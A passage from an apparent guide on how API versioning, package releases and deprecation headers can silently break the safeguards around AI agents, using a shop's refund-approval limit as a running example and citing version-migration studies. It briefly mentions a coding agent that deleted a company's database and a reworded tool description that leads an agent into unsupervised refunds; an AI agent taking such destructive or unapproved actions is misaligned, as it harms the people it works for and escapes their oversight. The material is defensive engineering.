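A pin mainly preserves the form of requests and responses, meaning the names and types of parameters and fields, and which of them the provider requires. It can also preserve what an action does. Stripe, for example, tied two changes like this to dated versions, so clients that stayed on an older version didn't get them. Under version `2019-12-03`, when a business cancels an invoice, the customer gets back any credit applied to it. Under earlier versions, the customer lost the credit unless the business had set an option. Since `2019-03-14`, Stripe has created a subscription even if the first payment fails, and marked it as incomplete. A safeguard that took a successful reply as proof of payment would have worked under the older version but not the newer one.

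Providers apply many other changes to every version. GitHub, for example, adds new operations to all the versions it supports, so an agent with a broad token can gain access to new operations without changing its pinned version. For the refund rule, a pin preserves the meaning of the amount field. It also preserves the default for a missing amount if the provider follows something like AIP-180, but it probably wouldn't stop the provider from making a required amount optional.

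GitHub reserves the right to make a breaking change to an existing version if it finds a critical vulnerability, a risk of exposing data or a severe reliability problem. It promises to explain such changes and to give notice where feasible, but may make them without notice. These changes should be rare, and most would reduce harm, but they can still break a safeguard that depends on the old behaviour, as Railway's delayed deletion did.

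Shopify's documentation lists the parts of its platform that have no version and might change at any time. These include the endpoints for OAuth, the protocol by which a merchant gives an app access to a shop. One of the OAuth resources is `AccessScope`, which covers the permissions an app holds. A safeguard that queries Shopify for the permissions of the agent's token before approving a call therefore relies on an unversioned response.

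Account settings can change what an agent's requests do even when the API version is pinned. Under Stripe versions before `2023-08-16`, a payment that didn't specify its methods accepted only cards. From that version on, it accepts any method enabled in the dashboard. An employee who adds a bank payment method there changes what the agent's requests do without any change to the code or API version. If the refund tests covered only cards, they no longer cover everything the agent can refund.

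Someone else may also control the setting. Stripe's *Platform Controls for connected accounts* explains that platforms can make payouts and change payout schedules for newly created accounts on their users' behalf. Suppose a shop has its sales income paid out to its bank every day, partly so that little money is left in the account for a faulty agent to refund. A platform that moved the shop to monthly payouts would remove that protection without changing the shop's API version.

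Pinning an API version would not have exempted a client from Google Drive's 30-day limit on trashed files or Railway's 48-hour window for deleted volumes. Providers usually use one storage system for all their API versions, and it would be odd for them to keep files longer because an older client deleted them.

A team should assume that pinning an API version doesn't stop the provider's fraud rules from changing. Stripe's upgrade guide says a version controls API and webhook behaviour, such as the parameters a client can send and the properties it gets back, but its examples don't include fraud rules. A provider also has the same reason to apply fraud rules to everyone at once as Railway had with its delayed deletion.

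The software behind an API version can change. GitHub's *API Versions*, in the edition for Enterprise Server (a form of GitHub that companies run on their own machines), explains that an administrator can upgrade the server and keep the same API version. The documented request format stays the same, but different code handles the requests, so anything the documentation doesn't specify, such as the order of a list or how long an operation takes, may change.

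### Testing a refund rule against the next version

A team can use the single-request override to retest a safeguard before upgrading. Suppose the shop's Stripe account is on `2022-08-01` and, following the earlier advice, the shop requires a person to approve any refund that would take the total refunds on one order above 500 dollars. Before each refund, the safeguard fetches the original charge, adds the new refund to those listed there, and compares the sum with 50,000 cents.

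The next version is `2022-11-15`. Stripe's notes for it contain a change that sounds like a matter of performance: the record of a charge no longer includes its list of refunds unless the client asks for it. The team runs three tests in a sandbox, naming `2022-08-01` in every request. It then runs them again on new orders, with `2022-11-15` in the header and nothing else changed. If the safeguard's code treats a missing list as an empty one, the results will look like this:

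| Test | `2022-08-01` | `2022-11-15` |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 499 dollars on a new order | Goes through | Goes through |
| Refund 501 dollars on a new order | Stops for approval | Stops for approval |
| Refund 400 dollars, then 400 more, on a 900-dollar order | Second refund stops | Second refund goes through |

No request failed in either run, but the safeguard counted 400 dollars when it should have counted 800. The repair is small because Stripe lets the client ask for the list to be included. The team can then rerun the three tests. If the team had tested only single refunds, as in its original test, it would have upgraded with a limit that no longer worked.

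The team must also set the new version in the safeguard's own request for the charge, because the failure comes from that request. If the team had set it only in the agent's refund requests and left the safeguard on the account's default, both columns would have been identical. The limit would then have stopped working on the day of the upgrade, when the default changed. A safeguard in Java, Go or .NET can't switch versions with a header, so the team would have to test a copy built with a newer release of the library.

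Stripe also allows the header in live mode, but a refund test there would move real money. Webhooks need a separate step, and Stripe advises clients to create a second event destination on the newer version and test it before deleting the old one. While both are active, Stripe sends every event to each, so a safeguard that adds up refunds from events will count each refund twice unless its code recognises the duplicates. The limit would then be too strict for a while, which is safer than being too loose.

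A comparison of two versions on the same afternoon has a blind spot. If the provider has changed something for all versions since the last test, such as the time allowed for cancelling a refund, both runs will show the new behaviour and agree with each other. The team should therefore keep the full results of its last test and compare three sets:

- Old results against today's run on the old version. A difference here comes from a change that the pin didn't stop, or from a change in the shop's own settings.
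- Today's run on the old version against today's run on the new one. A difference here comes from the upgrade.

The tests should record whether the safeguard stopped the call, the provider's full reply, and the state afterwards, such as the remaining balance and whether someone could still cancel the refund.

According to Stripe's (2025) upgrade steps, the shop can roll back for 72 hours after upgrading its account's default version. If it does, Stripe resends, in the old format, any webhook messages that failed in the new one. Rolling back can't replace the test, because it doesn't recover refunds that have already gone out, and because nothing failed in this example, so the shop might not discover the fault within three days.

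On the day Shopify releases a version, it also publishes a release candidate for the next one, so teams could test `2026-07` from 1 April 2026, three months before its release. A release candidate can still change, so a team has to repeat at least part of the test on the final version. GitHub's API can list its supported versions, so a daily script could check the list and open a ticket when a new date appears.

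### Models that remember another version

A pin controls how the provider interprets a request, but the model that writes the request may have learned a different version in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow new documentation that contradicts their training data. The test covered 270 changes to Python libraries: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. All the changes came after December 2023, and all 11 models were trained on earlier data. Each model had to write a short example that used the changed function correctly.

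Ashik and colleagues gave the models either a short description of the change or the description and the full documentation. They first used another model to check whether the code adopted the change, and its results matched those of human reviewers in 91.4 per cent of 1,000 cases. They then ran the code that passed this check against the library release that introduced the change. With only the description, 74.6 per cent of the examples adopted the change, and 42.6 per cent of those ran. With the documentation as well, the figures rose to 92.9 and 66.4 per cent.

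The models did worst on modified functions. Even with the documentation, only 58.2 per cent of the examples that adopted the change ran, compared with about 77 per cent for replacements of deprecated functions. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what the model has learned. For GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, the share of examples with modified functions that ran fell from 77.7 per cent without the documentation to 70.2 per cent with it. When the models had to reason first and then check their own code, the average share of examples that ran across all changes rose from 66.4 to about 74 per cent.

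The failures that remained after this checking included 195 examples in which the model ignored the change completely, and 16.4 per cent of these used only the old function. In another 781, the model tried to adopt the change but the code didn't run, most often because of wrong parameters.

These results mean that giving an agent the documentation for a pinned version doesn't ensure that it writes requests for that version. If a team stays on an old version, its model may have learned the new one, and after an upgrade the model may still write requests in the old style. Ashik and colleagues also cite GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark in which models write code for a specified library version. The best models succeeded 48 to 51 per cent of the time.

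The study probably overstates the problem for current agents. Its design required models with old training data, and the largest were models with 34 billion parameters and small commercial ones such as GPT-4o mini. Much stronger models have appeared since. The study also looked at free-form Python code. An agent that fills in a tool definition has less room to use remembered names, because the software can reject any call that doesn't match the schema. The findings apply most directly to coding agents that write their own API requests, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

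In another respect, the study may understate the risk. It counted code as correct if it ran, so it could not detect a request that both versions accept but carry out differently. Stripe's change to cancelled invoices causes this kind of difference. A model that has learned the newer behaviour could tell a customer that cancelling an invoice will restore their credit, then cancel it through a shop pinned to an older version, and the customer would lose the credit. A schema check would find nothing wrong because the request would be valid and the response would indicate success. The team therefore needs a test that gives the agent such a task and then checks the customer's balance. It should repeat that test whenever it changes the model or the pin.

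## Semantic version numbers in the packages agents use

Agents usually call hosted APIs through packages, which are code that others have published for installation. Stripe's client libraries are packages, as are many of the command-line tools that coding agents run. Many agents also get tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for offering tools to AI agents, and developers often install these servers as packages. Most packages have version numbers like 2.1.0 instead of dates. Maintainers use the size of the step between version numbers to tell users how risky an upgrade is, so a safeguard team might plan to retest after big steps and ignore small ones.

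### What the three numbers promise

The dominant convention is semantic versioning, which Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of GitHub, first wrote down. Under the current rules, SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version has the form major.minor.patch. Maintainers raise:

- the major number when they make an incompatible change to the public API
- the minor number when they add functionality that is backward compatible, or mark part of the API as deprecated
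- the patch number when they only make backward-compatible bug fixes.

After version 2.1.0, a release that fixes a bug is numbered 2.1.1, one that adds a function is 2.2.0, and one that makes an incompatible change is 3.0.0. Maintainers must not alter a released version, so even a correction needs a new number. Versions that start with 0 are for initial development, and anything may change from one to the next.

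SemVer's compatibility promise covers only the public API, which maintainers must declare in the code or documentation. Undeclared behaviour can change in any release. SemVer defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects incorrect behaviour, so a patch can bring code back in line with its documentation even if users rely on the mistake. If that would hurt many users, the specification suggests a major release but leaves the choice to the maintainers' judgement.

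The MCP Registry, a public list of tool servers, has adopted parts of this scheme, according to the blog post *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026). It requires every server to have a version, recommends semantic versioning, and doesn't let publishers change a version after releasing it. A server can still report the wrong version. For example, `server-everything` reported 1.0.0 when its package was at 0.6.2. A team that copied the reported version into its test records would have believed the release was stable, but semantic versioning doesn't promise stability below 1.0.0. The team should record the package's version instead.

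### How a range lets a release through

Developers often accept a range of versions of a package rather than one. Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, describe a case from npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. The package `assetgraph-builder` depends on `assetgraph`, which depends on version `^4.0.0` of terser, a code compressor. The caret allows every release from 4.0.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. A tilde, as in `~4.0.0`, would allow only patches to 4.0, and a plain `4.0.0` would allow only that version.

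npm chose terser 4.6.10. In 4.3.0, a minor release, terser's maintainers had changed a default so that it wrapped certain functions in brackets, and the tests of `assetgraph-builder` began to fail. Nobody working on that package had decided to take the new default. The caret had let it in, and npm writes a caret by default whenever a developer adds a package.

A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in a working installation, including the packages that other packages depend on. If `assetgraph-builder` had kept a lock file with terser at 4.2.1, installations from that file would have used that version until somebody updated the entry. Without a lock file, the package manager selects versions again at each fresh installation. If the shop's agent uses a refund server with the range `^2.1.0` and no lock file, version 2.2.0 can reach the agent the next time a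 machine rebuilds the software.

Agents' configuration files often start a tool server with a command that downloads and runs it, which bypasses lock files. The command can name an exact version, such as `@acme/database-mcp@2.1.0`, an example from *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility*. If it instead names the `latest` tag of a container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs), the machine downloads whichever image the maintainer last published under that tag.

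Even when a team specifies an exact version of a server, the server's own dependencies can usually still change. Venturini and colleagues found that `ember-cli-chartjs` 2.1.1 could no longer be installed in April 2020, though its own code had not changed. In 2015, a patch to one of its dependencies had changed the type of object that a function returned. This broke nothing at the time, but almost three years later a patch to another package made that package reject the new type. For container images, the team can specify a digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents, which also fixes the dependencies.

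None of this prevents the hosted API from changing. A tool server that wraps Railway's `volumeDelete` could have kept the same version, and even the same digest, when Railway introduced its 48-hour delay.

### How often releases break the promise

The early evidence comes from Maven Central, the main repository for Java libraries. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, took a snapshot from July 2011 and compared the compiled code of successive releases. They counted a change as breaking if it could stop existing compiled programs from linking to the library, for example because a function had been removed. They found such changes in 35.8 per cent of major releases, 35.7 per cent of minor releases and 23.8 per cent of patches. On these figures, major releases were almost no more likely than minor ones to contain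 breaking changes.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the study with a more accurate tool. They ignored libraries that no outside project used, and code that maintainers had marked as internal or experimental. The original study had found breaking changes in about 36 per cent of both major and minor releases. On the same 2011 snapshot, they found them in about 73 per cent of major releases and 50 per cent of minor ones, while the share of patches with breaking changes hardly changed.

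They then analysed 119,879 upgrades from a September 2018 snapshot and reported that 83.4 per cent complied with semantic versioning. That figure includes major releases and 0.x versions, which always comply because semantic versioning allows them to contain breaking changes. Among minor releases and patches, 20.1 per cent contained a breaking change, though the share fell from 67.7 per cent in 2005 to 16.0 per cent in 2018.

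Most of these breaking changes didn't affect clients, because the clients didn't use the part that changed. Ochoa and colleagues sampled 15,701 pairs of clients and library upgrades, and estimated that 7.9 per cent of the clients would fail if they upgraded to the next release.

To find actual failures, Venturini and colleagues drew 384 npm packages at random, deleted the lock files so that version ranges took effect, and ran each package's own tests whenever one of its dependencies had changed. Of 3,230 releases tested, 1,276 failed. They traced the failures by hand and attributed 450 to a dependency. These affected 45 of the 384 packages, or 11.7 per cent. Of the 64 cases, minor releases and patches caused 28 each. The most common cause, in 25 cases, was a changed feature, such as a different default value. More than half of the cases came from indirect dependencies.

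Another 261 releases failed because something outside the package, such as data from an online service, was no longer available. Venturini and colleagues set these aside because no maintainer could fix them. For a safeguard team, these failures show that a package's version number does not reflect changes in the services it depends on.

Ochoa and colleagues' 7.9 per cent estimates the chance that one upgrade breaks one client, while Venturini and colleagues' 11.7 per cent is the share of packages that failed at least once over their recorded history. Those packages had a median of nine direct dependencies. The methods also miss different breaks. Comparing compiled code finds every removed function, including those that nobody calls, but misses a function that keeps its signature and behaves differently. Raemaekers and colleagues' tool recorded 16,768 changes to the value of a constant and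 classed them all as non-breaking. If a payments library stored its largest automatic refund as a constant, its maintainers could raise it tenfold and the tool would report no break. Running the client's tests can reveal such a change, but only if one of them depends on the value.

Researchers call these behavioural breaking changes, and estimates that include them can be much higher. Ochoa and colleagues cite a study by Mostafa and colleagues that found behavioural incompatibilities in 76.5 per cent of the releases it analysed. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies and 43 detection methods in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*. They found that the methods detect changes of form accurately but are limited in detecting changes of behaviour, and they list the failure of semantic versioning as a trust mechanism among the field's open problems. *Client–Library Compatibility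 Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) explains the limited detection: tools that read code without running it can't reliably detect changes in behaviour.

Developers disagree about whether a change in behaviour counts as breaking. In the interviews for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), all 17 practitioners regarded deletions and renamings as breaking, but only 5 treated changes in behaviour, such as a new time zone in a timestamp, as potentially breaking. Some deliberately changed behaviour to avoid changing the API's form. A maintainer who does not regard changes in behaviour as breaking can release a change in what an action does as a patch and believe the version number is correct.

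Even when a package correctly raises its major version number, the client may not notice the breaking change. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin that moved from version 3 to version 4 of lodash, a JavaScript library. In version 3, calling `sample` with a count of three returned three random items. In version 4, the same call ignores the count and returns one item, without an error. The plugin got an empty list of venues and failed six tests. If a shop used this call to pick three refunds a day for a person to check, its code would get a single refund instead of a list, and the daily check might well stop without anyone noticing.

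### Three releases that a major-only rule would miss

Suppose the shop retests its safeguards only when a package's major version number changes. Each of the following invented releases follows semantic versioning, or at least doesn't clearly break its rules.

A patch release can change a default that a safeguard depends on. The documentation for the shop's refund server promises a full refund when a call omits the amount, but a bug in version 2.1.3 fills in zero, and the provider rejects the request. The team tries this call, sees the error, and concludes that the approval rule doesn't need to handle a missing amount. Version 2.1.4 fixes the bug. The agent then omits the amount on a 4,000-dollar order, and the provider refunds the full sum with no approval prompt. The maintainers were right to call this release a patch, since it only made the code match its documentation.

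A minor release can add a destructive command that a deny list doesn't cover. For example, a team might deny `volumes delete` in a hosting company's command-line tool, and the next minor release might add `volumes purge`, which erases a volume without a grace period. The agent could use the new command because the deny rule doesn't match its name. An allow list would have blocked it. The sample configuration in *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* has both a list of tools to enable and a list that disables `drop_table`. If a team kept only the second list, a new `truncate_table` tool would be available to the model. Adding a tool is an ordinary change, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which collected the version histories of 515 MCP servers, includes it among its patterns of change.

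A minor release changes the refund tool's description from "Refund a payment once staff have confirmed the return" to "Refund a payment to resolve a complaint quickly". The tool's name, parameters and results stay the same, so an ordinary program would behave as before. But a model uses the description to decide when to call the tool, so it may now issue 400 dollar refunds that it would previously have left to staff, all of them below the approval threshold. The shop's old test would still pass, because it feeds fixed tool calls to the approval rule without having the model choose them. Only a test that gives the agent a set of complaints and counts its refunds would detect the change.

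Tool descriptions sometimes change when nothing else does, and *MCPEvol-Bench* lists this as a separate pattern. It is less clear how much these changes matter. Outdated examples in tool descriptions barely lowered accuracy in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers measured whether calls were correct, not how often the model chose a risky one. Semantic versioning does little to flag such changes. Maintainers may declare their API in documentation, so a strict maintainer could treat a new description as an incompatible change, but nothing requires this. A proposal for versioning MCP tools would require a major release for breaking changes to a tool's schema, but not for changes to the wording of its description.

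### Using the number to order retests

The 2018 data from Ochoa and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a rule that triggers retesting only on major upgrades would miss. The last column of the table below multiplies the failure rate for each type of upgrade by the number of client and library pairs that faced it.

| Upgrade | Releases with a break | Clients that would fail | Approximate share of all client failures |
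|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.x | 26.7% | 16.8% | 21% |
| Major | 61.8% | 11.7% | 15% |
| Minor | 37.9% | 7.8% | 38% |
| Patch | 14.6% | 5.0% | 27% |

A team that retested only on major releases would have missed about 85 per cent of the failures, because minor releases and patches are much more common. Retesting on 0.x versions as well would still have missed about 64 per cent. These failures were all Java linking errors, and nobody seems to have measured how safety-relevant changes are divided among major, minor and patch releases. But the invented releases above could all legitimately be minor releases or patches, so there is little reason to expect safety-relevant changes to be concentrated in major ones.

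If several packages change in one week and the retests need people's time, the team should start with major releases and 0.x versions, which are the most likely to break something. Minor releases of tool servers and command-line tools should come next, ahead of other minor releases, because maintainers who follow semantic versioning add new commands in minor releases. Patches can wait longest, but they still need retesting because a client is almost half as likely to fail on a patch as on a major release.

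Any change to the lock file or the image digest should trigger a retest, whichever part of the version number changed. The team should store both with its test results so that, if a refund goes wrong, it can quickly check whether the agent was running the code the tests covered.

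## The Deprecation and Sunset headers and providers' retirement policies

A team can usually postpone upgrading a package, but it can't keep using a retired part of a hosted API past the date the provider sets. Two standard HTTP headers let providers announce a retirement in the responses an agent already receives. `Deprecation` gives the date from which developers should no longer rely on a resource, even though it still works. `Sunset` gives the date on which the provider expects the resource to stop responding. Few providers send either header, so a safeguard team also has to know what providers promise in their written policies and what its agent will do on the day an endpoint disappears.

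### Two dates in one response

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most of the internet's protocols, published the definitions of both headers in its RFC series. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) defines `Sunset` in RFC 8594, an informational document. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines `Deprecation` in RFC 9745, a proposed standard. Neither document requires providers to send the header it defines, so the difference in status matters little to a safeguard team.

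Each header holds a date, but the formats differ for historical reasons. `Sunset` uses an HTTP date such as `Wed, 11 Nov 2026 11:11:11 GMT`. `Deprecation` uses an `@` followed by the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so `@1688169599` is the last second of 30 June 2023. A `Deprecation` date can be in the past or the future, but a `Sunset` date should be in the future. Wilde advises clients to read a past `Sunset` date as meaning that the resource may disappear at any moment.

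Suppose the shop's agent makes a 20-dollar refund on 15 October 2026, and the provider's response begins like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Deprecation: @1790812800
Sunset: Thu, 01 Apr 2027 00:00:00 GMT
Link: </docs/refunds-v1>; rel="deprecation"; type="text/html"
Link: </docs/retirement>; rel="sunset"; type="text/html"
```

- The first line means that the provider accepted the refund. A monitor that looks only for errors would stop here.
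- The `Deprecation` line puts the deprecation at midnight UTC at the start of 1 October 2026, two weeks before this response.
- The `Sunset` line gives the shop until 1 April 2027, when the provider expects the endpoint to stop responding.
- The first `Link` line points to a page about the deprecation, which may include a guide to moving to a replacement. A provider can send this link without a `Deprecation` header, to publish its policy before it deprecates anything.
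- The second `Link` line points to the provider's retirement policy, which may describe how much notice it gives and which error a retired endpoint returns.

The `Sunset` date must not be earlier than the `Deprecation` date. If it is, developers should ask the provider which is right. The rule sets no minimum gap, so it allows a provider to deprecate and retire an endpoint at the same time.

The standards for these headers contain faulty examples. In one of Dalal and Wilde's, the `Sunset` date ends in `UTC`, although HTTP dates must end in `GMT`. The IETF's page for the document lists no erratum. Wilde's first example gives 31 December 2018 as a Saturday, when it was a Monday. A strict parser might discard a date that a provider had copied from either example. `Deprecation` also has an older form, because early drafts allowed an HTTP date or the word `true`. The shop's software should therefore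 store the raw text of each header and alert someone when it can't read the value, because treating an unreadable header as missing would lose the warning.

### Which part of the API a header covers

By default, each header applies only to the resource that returned it, meaning whatever is at that web address. A provider may widen the scope. Dalal and Wilde describe an API that sends `Deprecation` only on its home document but applies it to every resource in the API. The provider would normally document such a rule, but a client written without that documentation would treat the header as covering only the home document.

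An agent that issues refunds doesn't normally need to request the home document, so its logs might contain no sign that the provider is retiring the whole API. The team can detect the retirement notice by having a script fetch the home document daily and record any new header.

The opposite problem arises with GraphQL, a style of API in which all operations usually share one web address. Dalal and Wilde's last draft lists Apollo, which makes GraphQL software, as returning the header when a client uses deprecated functionality. Read strictly, a header on that address would deprecate the entire API, though the provider may mean only a single field. The team would have to look up the original request and compare it with the provider's schema.

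### What the dates leave out

Both documents describe their headers as hints. A resource may disappear before its `Sunset` date or keep working after it. Wilde warns that an intermediary between the client and the provider may have inserted the header, and that the provider may change or withdraw the date. Storing the day each value first appeared is useful because a date that moves closer leaves less time for testing than the team had planned.

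According to Wilde, the definitive way to find out whether a resource is available is to try it, but a successful call to the shop's refund endpoint moves money. The team can instead list past refunds or try a refund in the provider's test environment. Neither is conclusive, because the provider may retire listing and issuing refunds on different days, and the test environment may follow its own timetable.

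The dates don't describe the replacement either. The shop needs to know whether the new refund endpoint counts in cents, what it does when the amount is missing, and whether staff can cancel its refunds. The linked page may have the answers, though Dalal and Wilde tell developers to check that such documentation is authentic and accurate. Wilde is especially wary of migration rules that software can read and apply, since a false rule could send a client's requests to somebody else's address. An agent that can open the linked page and act on its text creates the same danger, so a person should read the page and change the address.

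The Deprecation and Sunset headers don't cover changes that retire nothing. When Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions, it kept `volumeDelete` in service, so it had nothing to deprecate.

### After the deprecation date

RFC 9745 gives safeguard teams their strongest reason to retest. Dalal and Wilde write that after the deprecation date, client developers "MUST no longer assume that the behavior of the resource will remain the same". In IETF documents, a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement.

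This seems to conflict with the rest of the document, which states that deprecation doesn't change any behaviour and that clients can use the resource as before. The two statements are compatible if one is about the announcement and the other about what may happen later. Declaring an endpoint deprecated changes nothing that day, but from then on the client has no grounds for expecting the endpoint to stay as it was.

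The shop's old refund test counts for something only while that expectation holds, so after 1 October the team needs a new one.

A provider could reply that the requirement binds only client developers and is not evidence of any change. An old endpoint might even be more stable than a new one. *Detecting Usage of Deprecated Web APIs via Tracing* (Bonorden and van Hoorn, 2024) summarises a common model of an API's life in which the provider stops adding features before retiring the API, and from then on makes only necessary changes such as security fixes. That is a reasonable argument for expecting few changes, but security fixes are the changes most likely to arrive without notice, and GitHub, for one, reserves the right to make them to existing versions.

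Dalal and Wilde also mention that a deprecated resource may become less efficient and respond more slowly, which they don't count as a functional change. If the provider gives the old refund endpoint less computing power, more of the shop's requests will time out after the provider has paid the refund, and more retries could pay the customer twice. A safeguard that looks up an order's earlier refunds may time out too, and some safeguards let a call through when a lookup fails. The retest should therefore include slow responses.

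The team should retest more often than usual from the deprecation date until it has moved the agent to the replacement, because the uncertainty lasts until the sunset. If the Deprecation header arrives before the deprecation date, the team can also run the full tests once while the endpoint is still supported and keep the results for comparison.

A missing `Deprecation` header doesn't mean an endpoint will keep its behaviour. The standard doesn't guarantee this, and Railway's API shows that an endpoint without the header can change.

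### When Sunset marks the end of stored data

Wilde defined `Sunset` for any resource with a known lifetime, which can be a single record. In his example, an archive erases records after ten years. For a record created on 11 November 2016, the archive would send a `Sunset` date of 11 November 2026, though the archive itself would stay in service. He also gives the example of a pending order that disappears unless someone confirms it.

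A provider with a grace period for deletions could use the header in the same way. If Railway sent `Sunset` with the record of a deleted volume, the date could mark the end of the 48 hours in which an administrator can restore the volume. This hypothetical use would fit the header's definition.

The team typically has time to test a replacement before a provider retires an endpoint. But when a volume is due to be erased, someone has two days to save the data, and rerunning the safeguard's tests would not help. If the team's software turned every `Sunset` date into a retest ticket, the warning about the volume could sit in a queue until the data was gone.

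The URL can suggest whether a `Sunset` header applies to an endpoint, such as `/refunds`, or to one object, such as `/volumes/8841`. But a provider that is retiring its whole volumes API could send the header with every volume, so comparing several objects gives better evidence. If they all have the same sunset date, the provider is probably retiring the endpoint, whereas dates 48 hours after each object's deletion suggest a grace period. A `Deprecation` header alongside also points towards retirement, although a provider may send `Sunset` without one. If the provider has published a policy at the `sunset` link, it should make clear which case applies.

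Even a correctly understood date is a hint, so the data may be deleted earlier. Copies may also survive past the date, as Railway's disaster backups did, even though the resource has stopped responding. A gate that lets an agent delete something because a person can restore it should be designed as if the data will be deleted early. A rule that confirms the erasure of leaked personal data should treat the data as possibly still present until the provider confirms that it is gone.

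### How many providers send a warning

API Evangelist, a site that catalogues public APIs, counts which headers providers declare in their published API descriptions. Its *Deprecation* reports that three providers declare the `Deprecation` header, in 652 files, and its *Sunset* reports that six providers declare `Sunset`, in 787 files. The whole catalogue has 119,030 files from 26,641 providers, so about 0.5 per cent of files declare `Deprecation` and about 0.7 per cent declare `Sunset`.

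The share of providers that declare these headers would be harder to interpret. Only about 26 per cent of the providers that API Evangelist tracks publish a description in OpenAPI, the usual format for describing a web API to software, so the catalogue would reveal little about the rest. The count also misses any provider that sends the header without declaring it. API Evangelist insists that the low number is a finding and not a gap in the measurement, but the count is better evidence about descriptions than about live responses. It still shows that a team is unlikely to learn of a retirement by searching descriptions for these headers.

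The same catalogue suggests that legal requirements can change this. API Evangelist's *Versioning & Lifecycle* lists 122 providers that declare `x-v`, a version-selection header that Australian law requires. No law requires `Sunset` or `Deprecation` by name.

Some providers use their own headers. Dalal and Wilde listed several in their last draft and, as planned, removed the list before publication. The IETF hadn't verified the entries, and some may be out of date.

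| Header | Organisation |
|---|---|
| `X-API-Deprecation-Date` and `X-API-Deprecation-Info` | Zapier |
| `Deprecated` | IBM |
| `PayPal-Deprecated` | PayPal |
| `X-API-Warn` | Clearbit |
| `Warning`, with code 299 | UltiPro |

Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, also uses `Warning`, although the IETF removed that header from the HTTP specification in 2022, as Bonorden and van Hoorn note. A logger that checked only for the two standard names would miss every header in the table. Searching header names for "deprecat", "sunset" and "warn" would find them all, with some false alarms.

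Logging is also especially useful for agents, which may choose their requests while they run, so the usual method of reading the client's code can miss deprecated calls. Bonorden and van Hoorn recorded the calls that programs made and checked each one against the response, the API's description or a list of known deprecations. On three projects, their method raised no false alarms and had a recall of 95 per cent. The method can't report an endpoint that the agent hasn't called yet, such as one it would use only to reverse a mistake.

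### Deprecation notices in API descriptions

Providers can also mark an operation as deprecated in its OpenAPI description, using a field available since 2017. Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020), in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, tested how often such notices came before a breaking change. They compared successive versions of descriptions downloaded from a public directory in October 2019 and found 251 versions that removed or altered something. For 219 of these (87.3 per cent), the previous version contained no deprecation notice.

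Some of the remaining 32 versions may not have given useful warning either, because Yasmin and colleagues didn't check whether the deprecated item was the one that changed. But the sample was narrow, with Microsoft's Azure cloud service accounting for 102 of the 133 APIs with breaking changes.

Smaller changes were more likely to arrive without notice. The median number of affected operations was five for changes without notice and ten for changes with notice. A provider may reasonably think that a small change will affect few clients, but a safeguard can depend on a single operation, such as the one that lists an order's refunds.

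Notices also lacked detail. Yasmin and colleagues examined 219 APIs whose latest descriptions mentioned deprecation, and their keyword search found that 214 never gave a removal time. Only three sent a warning in their responses. Jira and Kubernetes used headers, and NBA Stats put a message in a 404 error. In 71 of the APIs, deprecation affected every operation, sometimes because they all shared one deprecated parameter. A retesting trigger based on these notices would have fired for the whole API in all 71.

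*To deprecate or to simply drop operations?* (Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso, 2022) studied the edit histories of 41,627 API descriptions on GitHub. Developers removed operations without deprecating them first in 10,242 of these histories, and deprecated an operation before removing it in only 263. Of the 67,577 removed operations, 466 had been marked as deprecated first.

When a notice did come first, the median time to removal was 9.8 days and the average was 66 days. The median would leave a team very little time to retest, but it may not apply to live services because the files include projects still in development, where a developer can delete an operation that no client has ever used. Developers later restored the operation in about 11 per cent of removals, which also suggests that many of the edits were drafts.

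Most deprecated operations weren't removed during the period studied. Of those marked in the dedicated field, only 5.2 per cent were. Deprecation notices still matter for testing, because the provider may feel free to change an operation's behaviour for as long as it stays deprecated, which can be years. The operation needs more frequent tests throughout that time.

Both studies ended before RFC 9745 appeared, and both concern breaking changes. Neither measured how often providers announce a change in the harm an operation can do.

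### Notice periods in written policies

Since these headers are rare, written policies are often the only source of a retirement date. GitHub and Shopify, for example, promise to support each API version for a minimum period. Shopify's practice resembles a pattern that Bonorden and van Hoorn call a limited lifetime guarantee, in which the provider announces the end date when it introduces the API. A team can then set its retest deadline when it adopts the version.

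In the pattern called aggressive obsolescence, the provider enforces strict deadlines for removing old versions. When a provider instead keeps two versions in production, the team can run the same refund tests against both the old and the new. Providers also label some interfaces as previews, which may change without being deprecated first, so a team that lets an agent use a preview can't expect notice.

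A provider may give advance notice of an endpoint's retirement but not of its deprecation. Dalal and Wilde describe one possible policy in which the provider always signals a deprecation a fixed number of days ahead, and another in which it deprecates the resource first and signals this afterwards. Under the second, the warning time for the deprecation date is negative, and the endpoint may already have changed by the time the team reads the notice.

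The technical rules under the EU's second Payment Services Directive require banks to publish, at least three months in advance, any change to the technical specification of the interface that payment firms use, except in emergencies. API Evangelist adds that banks must provide a testing window, and observes that they announce these dates everywhere except in a header that software could read.

The EU rule is broader than most providers' policies because it covers any change to the specification, even one that doesn't break code. It could still miss a change in consequences that the specification doesn't describe, such as a shorter period for recalling a payment. The banks owe the notice to authorised payment firms, so a shop that uses such a firm would hear of the change only if the firm passed the notice on.

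Some providers switch an old endpoint off for a few hours before the final date, to reach developers who have missed the announcements. GitHub did this in autumn 2020, before it stopped accepting passwords on its API. A team that knows the hours in advance can block risky tools and watch what its agent does without the endpoint, instead of letting the agent run into the failure unsupervised.

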